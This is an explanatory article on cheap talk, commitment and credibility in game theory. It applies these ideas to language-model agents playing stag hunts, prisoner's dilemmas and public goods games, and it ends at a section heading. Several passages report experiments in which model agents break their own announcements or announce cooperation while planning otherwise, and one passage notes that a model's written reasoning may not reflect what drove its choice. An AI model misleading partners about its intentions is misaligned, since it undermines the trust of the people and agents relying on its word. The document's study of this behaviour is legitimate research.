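# How AI agents interpret cheap talk and commitment in strategic interaction

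## What are cheap talk and commitment, and what is it to interpret an announcement?

In game theory, the mathematical study of decisions whose results depend on what several parties do, cheap talk is communication that has no direct effect on anyone's payoff and binds nobody. A commitment is a declaration that the speaker cannot go back on, or can go back on only by accepting a lower payoff. Economists developed both ideas to study people, firms and governments. Researchers now apply them to language-model agents, which are programs in which a large language model, like those behind ChatGPT or Claude, chooses actions as well as writing text. When several agents negotiate, share out work or play a test game, they often announce what they intend to do, and usually nothing holds them to it. The agent receiving an announcement has to form an expectation of what the sender will actually do. How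 it does that, and whether models from different developers do it the same way, affects which agents gain and which lose when they interact.

### The vocabulary of games

In a game, each player chooses from a set of actions. The players' choices together determine each player's payoff, a number that represents how good the result is for that player. Myerson (2009), in *Learning from Schelling's Strategy of Conflict*, uses an example in which each of two players can be friendly or aggressive. If both are friendly, each gets 50. If both are aggressive, each gets 20. If one is friendly and the other is aggressive, the friendly player gets 0 and the aggressive player gets 40.

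A best response is the action that gives a player the highest payoff, given what the others do. In Myerson's game, the best response to friendliness is friendliness (50 beats 40) and the best response to aggression is aggression (20 beats 0). A Nash equilibrium is a set of actions, one for each player, in which every action is a best response to the rest, so no player gains by changing only her own action. Mutual friendliness and mutual aggression are both equilibria here, although both players are worse off under mutual aggression. Game theorists call this structure a stag hunt, after a story about hunters who can catch a stag only together but can each catch a hare alone. A player's best action depends on what she expects the other to do, which is why talk might help.

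Expectations matter less in the prisoner's dilemma. *Cheap Talk* (Farrell and Rabin, 1996) presents it as a joint enterprise in which two partners each choose high or low effort. If both choose high effort, they get 7 each, and if both choose low effort, they get 6 each. If only one chooses high effort, that partner gets 5 and the other gets 8. Low effort is a dominant action because it gives a higher payoff whatever the other partner does (8 against 7, or 6 against 5). If both partners choose it, they each get 6, when they could have had 7 by both choosing high effort.

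Players meet only once in a one-shot game, but play the same game over several rounds in a repeated game. Repetition lets a player compare what another player announced in the previous round with what that player then did.

### From cheap talk to commitment

Farrell and Rabin define cheap talk as costless, nonbinding and nonverifiable messages that may affect the listener's beliefs. Wolitzky's *Lecture 4* (2024), from a course at MIT, formally defines a cheap-talk message as one that is irrelevant to payoffs. If *a* stands for everyone's actions and *m* for the messages sent before them, then for any given *a*, a player's payoff *u*(*a*, *m*) is the same for every *m*. Talk can still change what players earn by changing how they act.

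Cheap talk can be about a fact that only the speaker knows, such as a job applicant's ability, or about what the speaker is going to do. For agents playing games, an announcement is the second kind. According to *Truthful AI Advisors* (2026), a benchmark of honesty, cheap talk also describes the advice that language models give, because a model usually speaks after it has seen the relevant facts and cannot commit to a rule that outsiders could check.

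Schelling's *An Essay on Bargaining* (1956) gives the classic account of commitment. A buyer values a house at $20,000 and wants the seller to believe that he will pay no more than $16,000. Merely saying so will not convince the seller, who knows what the house is worth to the buyer. But suppose the buyer makes an enforceable bet with a third party under which he forfeits $5,000 if he pays more than $16,000. At a price of $17,000, the house would cost him $22,000, more than it is worth to him, so he would rather walk away. He has made his claim true by changing his own payoffs. The tactic works only if the seller can see the bet. It also risks losing the sale, which happens if the seller has committed in the same way to accepting no less than $19,000.

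Much of what people say in ordinary life falls between cheap talk and binding commitment. A promise may put the speaker's reputation at stake. Schelling observes that a loud declaration can bind a negotiator who would lose face by retreating from it, but only if other people learn of both the declaration and the outcome. Repeated games create some of this pressure on their own, because a message that is cheap talk within one round may still hurt the sender later if partners who have seen a broken promise stop cooperating. *Cooperate to Compete* (2026), a study of language models that negotiate in a game of conquest, describes repeated cheap talk as a way for agents to revise their beliefs about who is reliable.

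A costly signal works differently, because the speaker makes a sacrifice when sending it and remains free afterwards. In the usual example, an able worker may study longer than a less able one would find worthwhile, so an employer can infer ability from years of education. An enforceable contract binds the speaker by attaching a penalty to breach, though less firmly than it seems. Schelling points out that in the house example, the seller could pay the third party a modest sum to release the buyer from the bet. Announcements therefore bind to different degrees.

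Whether an announcement is binding can also depend on who is speaking. Schelling imagines a population in which only the members of one sect regard the words "cross my heart" as binding. If everybody knows who belongs, a member who offers $16,000 with those words has made a final offer, while an outsider who asks for $19,000 is still bargaining. The example fits fairly well with groups of agents that run on different models. *When Agents Lie* (Shi, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) concludes from an experiment with three models that some treat announcements as binding and others treat them as cheap talk. Every announcement was cheap talk under the rules of that experiment, so the difference, if it is real, lies in how the listeners interpreted the announcements. The paper uses "commitment breaking" for any action that departs from the agent's own announcement, but "broken announcement" is a safer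 term because no agent had committed itself to anything in Schelling's sense.

### Reading an announcement

A reading is the step from an announcement to an expectation. One can write it as a function:

*q* = *r*(message, speaker, game, history)

The result *q* is a credence, the probability that the listener assigns to the speaker doing what it announced. It depends on the message, the speaker, the history of play and the game. "I will hunt stag" and "perhaps stag" are different messages. The same message may deserve more trust from one speaker than from another, and less from a speaker who broke its word in the previous round. The game matters because it gives the speaker reasons to tell the truth or to lie. A colleague who wants company at dinner has no motive to name the wrong restaurant, but a partner in the prisoner's dilemma wants the listener to believe her when she announces "high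 effort", whatever she intends to do.

Farrell and Rabin describe people as starting from the literal meaning of an announcement and then asking why the speaker would want them to believe it. A listener can therefore fail to understand an announcement, or understand it and still not believe it. The equilibrium theory of cheap talk addresses when a listener should believe it. An observer can ascribe to a language model some credence in an announcement to explain its behaviour, as economists do with people, even if the model computes no probability. The ascription is good to the extent that it predicts the model's behaviour in other cases.

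An observer sees an agent's actions, which may have causes other than its credence in an announcement. Suppose that an agent hears three others announce "stag" and hunts stag itself. It may have believed them and worked out its best response. It may have taken "let's all hunt stag" as an instruction and obeyed, which is plausible for models trained to follow instructions. It may have imitated the others, picking the action whose name had just appeared three times in its input. Or stag may be its default action in this game, the one it would have chosen if nobody had spoken.

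The usual measure does not separate these cases. Shi and colleagues compute "announcement compliance", which records whether an agent's action is consistent with what another agent announced, and any of the four causes may produce a match. Some games make the causes easier to tell apart. One that Shi and colleagues use is the El Farol bar problem, where an evening out is fun only if fewer than half the players go. If everyone else announces "go", an agent that believes them should stay at home, while one that imitates them will go, so low compliance in this game can be a sign of belief.

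When a game has a dominant action, a payoff-maximiser's choice does not show whether it believes an announcement. In the Diner's Dilemma, five players split a restaurant bill equally, and each does better by ordering the expensive dish, whatever the others order. Among the models that Shi and colleagues tested, OpenAI's GPT-5.2 and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 ordered it regardless of what an agent running on Meta's Llama 4 Maverick had announced. A payoff-maximiser that believed every word would have done the same, so the orders alone do not show how much the two models believed the announcements. An agent that answers an announcement of "cheap" with a cheap order must be influenced by something besides its beliefs and its own payoff, such as a wish to repay cooperation with cooperation, which Farrell and Rabin note that people often seem to have.

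### A stag hunt with four players

The stag hunt is a better game for studying credences because the best action depends on them. In *Byzantine Cheap Talk*, El Mir, Takáč and Lahlou (2026) had language models play a four-player version. In each round, every agent broadcasts one word and then chooses stag or hare. Stag yields 10 if all four choose it and 0 otherwise, while hare always yields 3.

If all four agents announce "stag", one of them might give each of the other three the same probability *q* of keeping its word and treat their choices as independent. The chance that all three hunt stag is then *q*³, so hunting stag yields 10*q*³ on average, while hunting hare always yields 3. Stag is better only when *q*³ exceeds 0.3, which requires *q* to exceed about 0.67.

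Suppose two agents in this group have heard the same announcements. One has a credence of 0.6, so stag is worth 10 × 0.216, or 2.16, to it, and it hunts hare. The other has a credence of 0.8, so stag is worth 10 × 0.512, or 5.12, and it hunts stag. Both choose correctly given what they expect, but the more trusting agent gets 0 because the cautious one hunted hare, and the cautious one gets 3. The cautious agent has also broken its own announcement, though it may have meant "stag" when it spoke, then found that it didn't trust the other three announcements enough.

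The threshold for each credence rises with the size of the group, from 0.3 with two players to about 0.79 with six, because more players have to keep their word. If the credences differ, their product has to reach 0.3, so a single speaker whom the agent trusts less than 0.3 is enough to make hare the better choice, however much it trusts the other two. These thresholds assume that the other players act independently. If the other three run on the same model and see much the same text, they may well all keep their word or all break it. In the extreme case, where they always act alike, the chance of a full hunt is *q*, the threshold drops to 0.3, and the agent with a credence of 0.6 ought to hunt stag after all.

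Experiments with people have used the same kind of threshold. In *Pre-Play Communication and Credibility*, Charness (1998) had pairs of students play stag hunts in which one of them first sent a written message of intent. When the message promised the risky action, following it maximised the receiver's expected payoff only if the probability that the sender would keep the promise was high enough. That threshold ranged from 2/3 to 7/8 across versions of the game. Receivers followed such messages 94% of the time, with hardly any difference between versions, and senders kept their word equally often. If receivers were maximising their expected payoffs, those who followed a message must have had credences above 7/8 in the version with the highest threshold, but only above 2/3 in the version with the lowest. A receiver's choice shows only which side of the threshold their credence is on, so receivers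 with credences of 0.9 and 0.99 would act alike.

Two models in the reasoning texts that El Mir and colleagues collected roughly resemble the two agents in the example. In the opening round of one game, OpenAI's GPT-4o wrote that all players had said "stag" in some form but that their different use of capital letters might be a sign of uncertainty, and it chose hare as the safest option. In the fifth round of another game, Qwen2.5-72B, a model from the Chinese company Alibaba, saw the words "stag", "Together", "coordinate" and "pledge". One player had by then hunted hare four times in a row, but Qwen wrote that the words might be a sign of growing trust, and it chose stag. Taken at face value, these texts put GPT-4o below the threshold for choosing stag and Qwen above it, though imitation would also have led Qwen to choose stag. The comparison is loose because the two models had seen different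 histories, and a model's written reasoning may not be what produced its choice.

### Language-model agents, training and learning in context

A language model is a program that continues text. Its developer trains it by adjusting a very large set of numbers, called weights, until the model predicts text well, and then adjusts them further so that it follows instructions and answers in a preferred way. The weights normally stay fixed after that. To make an agent out of the model, experimenters write ordinary software that combines the rules, the payoffs and the messages so far into a text (the context), passes it to the model, and takes an action from the reply.

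In the experiments that bear on announcements, an agent's only memory of the game is the text in its context. In each round, Lorè, Zhu and Heydari (2026), in *Cheap Talk Stabilizes Strategic Interaction in LLM Agents*, give the model a report of earlier actions and payoffs, ask it for a message, show it the partner's message and then ask for its choice. Shi and colleagues also have their agents write a trust score from 1 to 5 and a short comment on every other player after each round, and the software inserts both into the next round's planning prompt. An agent may therefore read in its prompt that it gave some player 2 out of 5 for announcing the cheap dish and ordering the expensive one. When an agent "learns" during a game not to trust that player, only this text changes, not the model's weights. Deleting the text would erase what the agent learned, and each new game in El Mir and colleagues'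 experiment does begin with an empty history.

Training fixes the function *r*, and play changes only the history that goes into it. A model's built-in reading is the output of *r* when the history is still empty. The place to look for it is Round 0, the first round of a repeated game, which the agents play before they know any outcome. Behavior in Round 0 also depends on the prompt, however. El Mir and colleagues told their agents that the broadcast word was non-binding "cheap talk" and that their sole objective was their own score. In the prompt for the last stage, Shi and colleagues asked for the agent's "actual" action and added that the choice was private, which suggests that announcements and actions may differ. A model that distrusts its partners in Round 0 may have picked up some of that distrust from the instructions. Training also determines how far a model's credence falls after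 a broken announcement, although the fall itself happens only in play.

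## When should a non-binding announcement be believed?

An announcement should change a listener's expectations only if the speaker would probably have said something else had the facts, or her plans, been different. That depends on how speakers use messages, which in turn depends on how they expect listeners to interpret them. Game theorists therefore look for equilibria in which the speaker's way of choosing messages and the listener's way of interpreting them are best responses to each other. A game can have several such equilibria, including one in which listeners ignore the messages.

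### Babbling and informative equilibria

Farrell and Rabin imagine a firm, Rayco, that has to give a new employee, Sally, one of two jobs. Sally knows whether her ability is high or low, and Rayco considers both equally likely. If she has high ability and gets the demanding job, she receives 2 and Rayco 1. If she has low ability and gets the undemanding job, she receives 1 and Rayco 3. Any other combination gives both 0. Sally has no reason to lie. If she states her ability and Rayco believes her, she earns 1.5 on average and Rayco earns 2.

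Now suppose that Rayco ignores whatever Sally says. It will always give her the undemanding job, which is worth 1.5 to it on average, against 0.5 for the demanding one. Since her words change nothing, Sally may as well say things unrelated to her ability, which makes Rayco right to ignore them. Game theorists call this a babbling equilibrium. Sally now earns only 0.5 and Rayco 1.5, but neither can do better by changing only their own behaviour. Sobel (2007) points out in *Signaling Games* that any cheap-talk game with an equilibrium has one in which the listener's beliefs stay the same whatever the message. This is true even when the two parties want exactly the same thing.

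The informative equilibrium also has many versions, because in the mathematics a message means only what the players use it to mean. Sally could say "swordfish" when her ability is high and "sauerkraut" when it is low, as long as Rayco understood the code. She could even say "my ability is low" when it is high, if Rayco also reversed the meaning.

Farrell and Rabin think that people who share a language would never babble in Sally's situation, because Rayco would understand her claim and see that she had no reason to lie. They then change the payoffs so that Sally gets 2 from the demanding job whatever her ability. A low-ability Sally would then also claim high ability, so Rayco would learn nothing from the claim. More generally, according to Sobel, cheap talk cannot influence the listener's action in equilibrium if every kind of speaker ranks the listener's possible actions in the same order.

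Taking words literally can favour an equilibrium that conveys less information. In another of Farrell and Rabin's examples, Sally knows which of two tasks is the efficient one. If Rayco hires her for the right task, she gets 2 and it gets 5. If it hires her for the wrong one, she gets 1 and it gets −2. If it makes her a manager who picks the task herself, each gets 3. In one equilibrium she reveals the right task and earns 2, but she would rather say "I won't tell you before you hire me". If Rayco understood her, it would make her a manager and get 3, because guessing the task would earn it only 1.5 on average. The revealing equilibrium survives only if Rayco interprets even this refusal as naming one of the tasks.

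### How much a biased speaker can convey

In *Strategic Information Transmission*, Crawford and Sobel (1982) analysed a game between a speaker and a listener whose interests partly agree. Researchers have since used the game to test language models. The speaker learns a number *t* and sends a message, and the listener then picks an action *a*. In the simplest version, *t* is equally likely to lie anywhere between 0 and 1. The listener loses (*a* − *t*)², so she wants her action to match *t*. The speaker loses (*a* − *t* − *b*)², so he wants the action to be higher than *t* by his bias *b*, set here to 0.1. He might be an official who knows what a public project should cost and would like to spend a little more.

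Precise claims cannot survive in this game. If the listener believed every number, the speaker would report *t* + 0.1. If she subtracted 0.1 to correct for this, he would add 0.2, and so on. Vague claims can survive. Suppose that he says only "low" or "high", and that the dividing point is *c*. On hearing "low", the listener does best to choose the middle of the lower interval, *c*/2, and on hearing "high" she chooses (1 + *c*)/2. A speaker whose number is exactly *c* must be indifferent between the two messages, since otherwise speakers just to one side of *c* would switch. His ideal action, *c* + 0.1, therefore lies halfway between the two actions:

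*c* + 0.1 = ½ [*c*/2 + (1 + *c*)/2] = *c*/2 + 0.25

This gives *c* = 0.3. Saying "low" leads to the action 0.15, and saying "high" leads to 0.65. A speaker with *t* = 0.25 would like 0.35, so he would exaggerate slightly if he could. But his only way to exaggerate is to say "high", and 0.65 is further from 0.35 than 0.15 is, so he truthfully says "low".

A third message does not fit. The same indifference condition at every dividing point makes each interval wider than the one below it by four times the bias, here 0.4. Three intervals would have widths of *w*, *w* + 0.4 and *w* + 0.8, which add up to more than 1 even if *w* is zero. In general, *N* messages are possible only if 2*bN*(*N* − 1) is less than 1. (Kono and Kandori (2021), in *Corrigendum to Crawford and Sobel (1982)*, found errors in the original proof that such equilibria exist, and repaired it. The theorem stands.)

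The next table follows from these formulas. It shows the most informative equilibrium at each bias.

| Bias | Largest number of distinct messages | Dividing points | Listener's average loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 7 | 0.02, 0.09, 0.19, 0.33, 0.51, 0.74 | 0.003 |
| 0.05 | 3 | 0.13, 0.47 | 0.016 |
| 0.1 | 2 | 0.3 | 0.031 |
| 0.2 | 2 | 0.1 | 0.061 |
| 0.25 or more | 1 (babbling) | none | 0.083 |

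At a bias of 0.2 the speaker still has two messages, but he says "high" nine times out of ten, so the listener learns little from it. From 0.25 upwards, babbling is the only equilibrium. The speaker also does worse when less information gets through. At a bias of 0.1 his average loss is 0.041 in the two-message equilibrium and 0.093 under babbling, so he would gain if he could credibly send more precise messages.

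Babbling remains an equilibrium at every bias, and theorists have looked for a principle that rules it out. Farrell suggested that a listener should believe a new statement if the speakers who would want her to believe it are exactly those it describes. In the two-message equilibrium above, a speaker might say "*t* is above 0.63". A listener who believed him would choose about 0.82, and only speakers above 0.63 prefer that to the 0.65 they would get otherwise, so the statement is credible. But once listeners accept it, "high" no longer means what it did and the equilibrium collapses. Sobel reports that in the leading examples of cheap talk, no equilibrium passes Farrell's test. He prefers a milder test, which requires that the speaker with the lowest number do at least as well as he would if the listener knew that number. With a bias of 0.1, this speaker wants the listener to choose 0.1.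 She chooses 0.15 in the two-message equilibrium, 0.5 under babbling and 0 if she knows his number, so babbling fails and the two-message equilibrium passes. Whether listeners follow either principle is an empirical question.

### Announcing what one will do

A speaker can still change an intention after announcing it, unlike a number or an ability, and she may do so because of how she expects the listener to react. Farrell and Rabin therefore have the listener consider her incentives both when she speaks and when she acts. An announcement is self-signalling if the speaker wants the listener to believe it when it is true but not when it is false. It is self-committing if carrying it out is best for her once she thinks he believes it. Nothing binds her in either case, so even a self-committing announcement is cheap talk rather than a commitment.

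In the simplest case, Susan and Roberto want to eat together, and three restaurants are equally good. Susan says, "I'm off to Eatery 2." She wants Roberto to believe her if, and only if, she is really going there. If she thinks he believes her, she expects to find him there and so wants to go there herself. Her announcement passes both tests, so he has good reason to follow it.

"I will put in high effort" passes neither test in the prisoner's dilemma described earlier. If Susan thinks Roberto believes her and will choose high effort, she expects 7 from keeping her word and 8 from breaking it, so the announcement isn't self-committing. It isn't self-signalling either, because she gains from his high effort whether or not she keeps her word.

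The stag hunt is a harder case. Aumann (1990) argued in *Nash equilibria are not self-enforcing* that even an agreement to hunt stag conveys no information about what the players will do. In his version, each player gets 9 if both hunt stag and 7 if both hunt hare. If only one hunts stag, she gets 0 and the hare hunter gets 8. "I will hunt stag" is self-committing, because a speaker who expects the listener to hunt stag gets 9 from hunting stag and 8 from hunting hare. But a speaker who plans to hunt hare also wants the listener to hunt stag, since that gives her 8 instead of 7, so she would make the same announcement.

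If the objection is right, the announcement does not change *q*, the probability the listener gives to the speaker hunting stag. He should hunt stag only if *q* exceeds 7/8, because stag yields 9*q* on average and hare yields 8*q* + 7(1 − *q*). The speaker faces the same payoffs, so she will keep her word only if she thinks the probability that he will follow it is more than 7/8. Whether her announcement is true therefore depends partly on how she expects him to interpret it. Farrell and Rabin take the objection seriously but suspect that talk will still lead both players to hunt stag.

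Aumann's objection depends on whether a player can gain by misleading the others about its plans. In the four-player stag hunt that El Mir and colleagues gave to language models, hunting hare yields the same payoff whatever the others do, so a player who plans to hunt hare has no selfish reason to announce "stag" falsely. In Myerson's game of friendliness and aggression, an aggressive player does better against a friendly partner, so the objection applies to a promise of friendliness.

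When both players speak, their announcements can also conflict. Farrell and Rabin describe a couple who want to spend the evening together, though one prefers the opera and the other a prize fight. "I'm going to the opera" and "I'm going to the fight" each pass both tests, but if one person says the first and the other says the second, the couple still doesn't know where to meet. In a stag hunt, two matching announcements can be more reassuring than a single announcement. Cooper and colleagues (1992) ran a version in which the safe action always paid the same. Charness (2000) reports in *Self-Serving Cheap Talk* that pairs in the later rounds reached the better equilibrium 0% of the time without messages, 53% with a message from one player and 90% with messages from both.

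### Charness's test of the objection

Charness tested Aumann's objection by having students in Barcelona play stag hunts with written promises. A hare hunter earned 80 if the partner hunted stag and 70 if not, so every sender had a reason to say "stag", even one who planned to hunt hare. The students played ten rounds with changing partners, and the sender marked her intention on a slip of paper before either player chose.

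Other students played the same games without messages. They chose stag 35% of the time, and both partners chose it in only 16% of pairs. With a message from one partner, the figures were 91% and 86%, so the announcement evidently conveyed something. The students also did not simply follow whatever was announced. In a prisoner's dilemma with the same kind of slip, senders announced cooperation in 71 of 90 pairs, but only 7 of those 71 then cooperated, and only 6 of their partners did. In these two games at least, the students' behaviour fits the self-committing test well.

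Charness also ran a treatment in which the sender privately fixed her action before writing her message, and the receiver knew this. Senders kept only 84 of their 147 announcements of "stag", or 57%, and receivers followed almost the same share. The payoffs had not changed, and a strictly rational player would have no obvious reason to behave differently. But Farrell had predicted a difference of this kind, because a sender who has already chosen hare when she decides what to say looks much more like the liar in Aumann's argument. Of the six groups in this treatment, two hunted stag almost throughout, two soon settled on hare, and two were still mixed after ten rounds. With so few groups, the most cautious statistical test could not distinguish this treatment from play without messages.

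Charness's tables contain another sign that the self-signalling test matters. In his message-first stag hunts, 30 senders hunted hare, and 19 of them had announced "stag". When he repeated Cooper and colleagues' game, in which a hare hunter does not care what the partner does, 23 senders hunted hare and only 3 of them had announced "stag". Some of these senders may have changed their minds, but people seem to have been more willing to announce the wrong action when they stood to gain from it.

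An experiment by Clark, Kay and Sefton, which Charness summarises, came closer to Aumann's claim that such announcements convey nothing. Both players sent messages by computer. After both had announced the risky action, players chose it only 50% of the time under payoffs like Aumann's, compared with 96% under Cooper and colleagues' payoffs. When Charness tried the Aumann-like payoffs with a written message from one player, about 90% of senders and receivers chose the risky action. He suggests that two-way messages, the computer or different expectations among the students might explain the gap, but he cannot tell which from his data. Aumann's claim is too strong for people, though how much the announcements conveyed varied a great deal between two groups of students who faced the same payoffs.

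### Taking words at face value

Talk may work better than Aumann expected because some players mean what they say, or believe what they hear, and the rest take this into account. Kartik, Ottaviani and Squintani (2007) applied this idea to a biased speaker. According to the summary of their result in *Noisy talk* (Blume, Board and Kawamura, 2007), credulous listeners make possible an equilibrium in which the message fully reveals the truth, provided there is no upper limit to the numbers a speaker may report.

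In the quadratic example, suppose that half the listeners are credulous and act on whatever number they hear, the other half know how speakers exaggerate, and the speaker cannot tell which kind he is facing. With a bias of 0.1, he adds 0.2 to the true number *t*. The knowing listeners subtract 0.2 and choose exactly *t*, while the credulous ones overshoot by 0.2. The average action is *t* + 0.1, which is what he wanted. The exaggeration in this example equals the bias divided by the share of credulous listeners, so if only one listener in ten is credulous, the speaker adds 1. A knowing listener can decode the message only if she knows what share of listeners the speaker expects to be credulous.

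A dislike of lying can also favour informative talk. *Strategic Communication with Lying Costs* (Kartik) adds a cost of misreporting to the Crawford and Sobel model. According to Blume and colleagues, as that cost approaches zero, only the most informative of the original equilibria can be the limit. Chen (2006) reaches the same equilibrium by adding a few honest speakers and naive listeners and letting their number shrink. In both models, giving literal meaning even a small role is enough to rule out babbling.

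For announcements about actions, Crawford (2003) and Ellingsen and Östling (2010) use a related idea. They start with a player who takes words literally, then work out what a second player would do if they expected to face the first, and what a third would do if they expected to face the second. The outcome depends on the game. For example, suppose an attacker can strike on the left or the right, and a defender can guard only one side. If the defender believes the announcement "left", the attacker should say "left" and strike on the right. A defender who foresees this guards the right, and an attacker who foresees that strikes on the left. Each further step of reasoning reverses whether the defender should believe the announcement, so the defender has to guess how many steps the attacker has taken.

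In Aumann's stag hunt, the same procedure leads to trust. A speaker who expects the listener to believe her says "stag" and hunts stag, because she then gets 9 rather than the 8 she would get from hunting hare. A listener who expects this also hunts stag, and further steps of reasoning change nothing. But the result depends on where the reasoning starts. A speaker who thinks the listener will ignore her and choose at random expects 4.5 from stag and 7.5 from hare, so she hunts hare.

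Taking announcements at face value is a poor basis for cooperation in the prisoner's dilemma, even when players can imitate whoever does well. Song, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *Exploration enhances cooperation in the multi-agent communication system*, simulated a variant in which a cooperator gives up some payoff to give the partner a larger one. Each player followed one of eight rules for whether to send a cooperative signal, how to answer a signal and how to answer silence. When any player could meet any other, cooperation died out unless players occasionally tried a rule at random, and even then it recovered only slightly. Cooperation was more common when players met only a few fixed neighbours, which let cooperators cluster.

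### Earning belief over repeated rounds

When the same players interact repeatedly, a speaker can earn belief by keeping her word. In Sobel's 1985 theory of credibility, the listener does not know whether the speaker is a friend or an enemy. An enemy may tell the truth for a while to gain trust, then exploit that trust with one profitable lie.

A listener's confidence in his partner's announcements can grow as she keeps them. Suppose he thinks she is equally likely to be reliable, always keeping her word, or an opportunist who keeps it 60% of the time. His confidence in her first announcement is 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.6, or 0.8, which is below the 7/8 he needs to hunt stag in Aumann's stag hunt. If she keeps her word, the probability that she is reliable rises to 0.625 by Bayes' rule, and his confidence in her next announcement rises to 0.85. After she keeps a second announcement, his confidence reaches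 0.89, and he should hunt stag. If she breaks her word even once, he knows she is an opportunist, and his confidence falls to 0.6.

A real opportunist would break her word when she gained most from it, rather than at random, and keep it while the stakes were small or many rounds remained. In the extreme case, she imitates the reliable partner perfectly until the last round. The listener is right to believe each announcement before then, but cannot tell from them which kind of partner she is. This is one reason experimenters may hide the length of a game. Lorè and colleagues, for example, had their language models play ten rounds without telling them how many there would be.

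Repetition also changes the speaker's incentives. It can give her a reason to keep her word without making her first announcement informative. Farrell and Rabin consider two competing firms. One proposes that both restrict output, and that each return to normal competition if the other cheats. If the firms care enough about future profits, the proposal is self-committing. It is usually not self-signalling, because a firm that means to cheat still gains from one period in which its rival restricts output. It becomes self-signalling only if the punishment leaves the cheating firm worse off than if the firms had never tried to collude.

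### What people do

Laboratory studies suggest that people tell the truth more often than purely selfish players would. *Overcommunication in strategic information transmission games* (Cai and Wang, 2006) reports an experiment based on the Crawford and Sobel model, in which one person knows the state of the world and sends a message to another, who chooses an action. Messages carried more information, and receivers relied on them more, than even the most informative equilibrium allows. Average payoffs were still very close to the equilibrium prediction. Cai and Wang try to explain the pattern by sorting players into behavioural types and allowing for random errors in their choices.

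Farrell and Rabin draw a similar lesson from a bargaining experiment by Valley and colleagues. The bargainers, who had private information and could talk, gained more from trade than the theoretical maximum for selfish players. Farrell and Rabin interpret this result to mean that some people tell the truth despite incentives to lie.

These two experiments concern facts that the speaker already knows, and the results need not carry over to intentions. Blume, Lai and Lim treat the communication of intentions as a separate field and leave it out of their survey of experiments on private information. But the evidence on promises points in the same direction as the two experiments. Charness and Dufwenberg (2006) let one player send a free-form message to a partner, who then decided whether to trust the sender. Many senders promised to cooperate, and cooperation was more common than without messages,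 even though a trusted sender would have earned more by betraying his partner. They attribute this to guilt at disappointing somebody's expectations.

Vanberg (2008) tested that explanation by switching some players' partners after promises had been made. A player might then face someone who had been promised cooperation by a third person and expected as much as the original partner had. If players kept promises only out of guilt about disappointing expectations, they would treat both partners alike. They treated them differently, and Vanberg concluded that people care about keeping their own word for its own sake. A listener who faces such people has some reason, though not a reliable one, to believe announcements that fail Farrell and Rabin's tests. In Charness's prisoner's dilemma, senders who kept a promise to cooperate earned 30 points less than they would have by breaking it if the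 partner cooperated, and 60 less if the partner did not. About nine in ten broke it. These studies differ in their games, stakes and freedom to write a personal message, so they do not yield a single human rate of promise-keeping.

Listeners also vary in how much they trust messages. Lorè and colleagues review human experiments in which people gave biased messages too much weight and others in which they discounted information too heavily. They conclude that neither the theory of cheap talk nor the human experiments determine what to expect from language-model agents.

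### Why players need a shared convention

When a speaker in Aumann's stag hunt says "I will hunt stag", a listener can reasonably interpret the announcement in at least two ways. He may believe it, because a speaker who expects to be believed will hunt stag. He may also ignore it, because a speaker who expects to be ignored will hunt hare whatever she has said. Each interpretation is correct among players who share it. Players who share the first get 9 each, those who share the second get 7 each, and in neither case would a player gain by switching alone.

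A player cannot tell from the payoffs alone which kind of group she is in. Farrell and Rabin argue that people bring a common language to the game, along with ordinary habits of trust and suspicion, and that these select one equilibrium from the many. The convention need not be the best one available, but the players have to share it. If a speaker who expects to be believed meets a listener who ignores announcements and hunts hare, she hunts stag alone and gets 0, while he gets 8. He has done better than he would have with another sceptic, so unless something else shows him what he loses by being sceptical, he has little reason to change how he reads the next announcement.

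## Do announcements change what language models do, and is it the content that changes it?

Farrell and Rabin were writing about people, but language models are trained on text that people wrote and may have picked up similar habits of trust and suspicion. The first question is whether messages change what models do at all. If they do, the cause could be the content of the messages, the extra text, or the instructions that come with a message channel.

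Early models struggled to find their best response even in simple games. In *Strategic Reasoning with Language Models*, Gandhi, Sadigh and Goodman (2023) gave OpenAI's code-davinci-002 a set of 35 two-player games and asked for the best response to an opponent who ignores what others might be planning. It chose the right action in 10 of them, fewer than coin tosses would on average. After reading worked examples that compared the outcomes of each action, it was right in all 35. The researchers also wrote examples of how to infer hidden information from another player's behaviour, and tried their method in games with communication. If a model cannot find its best response, its choices tell us little about whether it believes an announcement, because it could believe it and still choose wrongly.

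### One word before a stag hunt

Madmoun and Lahlou (2025), in *Communication Enables Cooperation in LLM Agents*, found that talk greatly increased cooperation in the four-player stag hunt described earlier, in which stag pays 10 only if all four players choose it and hare always pays 3. The players ran on Mixtral-8x22B, Qwen2.5-72B, Llama-3.3-70B and DeepSeek-V3. When each player ran on a different model, the cooperation rate rose from 0% without communication to 96.7% when each player first broadcast one word. In groups made up of two pairs from the same model family, the rate rose from 52.2% to 100%, and the average total payoff rose from 17.9 to 30, the most a player can earn in three rounds. Madmoun and Lahlou do not state how many stag hunts they ran, but chance could hardly explain a rise from 0% to 96.7% unless the number was tiny.

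The words may have raised the agents' credences above this game's threshold of about 0.67. But agents with a message channel also received different instructions. They were asked for a message that would help them coordinate with the others, and then, when choosing an action, whether the words signalled an intent to cooperate or were a trick. Agents without a channel saw neither question, and their prompt drew attention to the risk of coordination failure. Some of the difference may therefore come from the hint that coordination was the aim, which could influence an agent even if it didn't believe the others' messages.

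The agents mostly settled on "stag", which made up 73% of the messages in cooperative rounds. Madmoun and Lahlou suggest that words such as "together" worked less well because they do not name an action, but their figures don't establish this. The other 27% of messages were different words, so in at least 27% of the cooperative rounds, the group cooperated even though at least one player had not said "stag".

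More cooperation did not always leave the agents better off. Madmoun and Lahlou also ran a public goods game with four players. Each player received 20 tokens per round and chose how many to put into a shared pot, which the software multiplied by 1.6 and divided equally. Players could then spend tokens to punish one another, and each token spent took three from the target. With messages, contributions rose from 48% to 71%, but the average payoff over ten rounds fell from 184 to 128.

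Madmoun and Lahlou explain that agents who signalled cooperation became targets for exploitation and punishment. But exploitation only moves tokens between players, so it cannot lower the average. Assuming the contribution rate is the share of tokens that players contributed, each player would have earned about 258 tokens without messages and 285 with them if nobody had punished anyone. Punishment must then have reduced each player's earnings by about 73 tokens without messages and 158 with them. The agents may have punished partners who contributed less than they had promised, but averages cannot show whether they did.

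When the multiplier was 4, contributions rose from 55% to 100% with messages, and cooperation by OpenAI's GPT-4o, GPT-4o-mini and o1-preview rose from 0% to 100%. But at that multiplier a player gets back one token for every token she contributes, so she loses nothing by contributing and has little reason to hold back even without messages.

### Messages made of numbers

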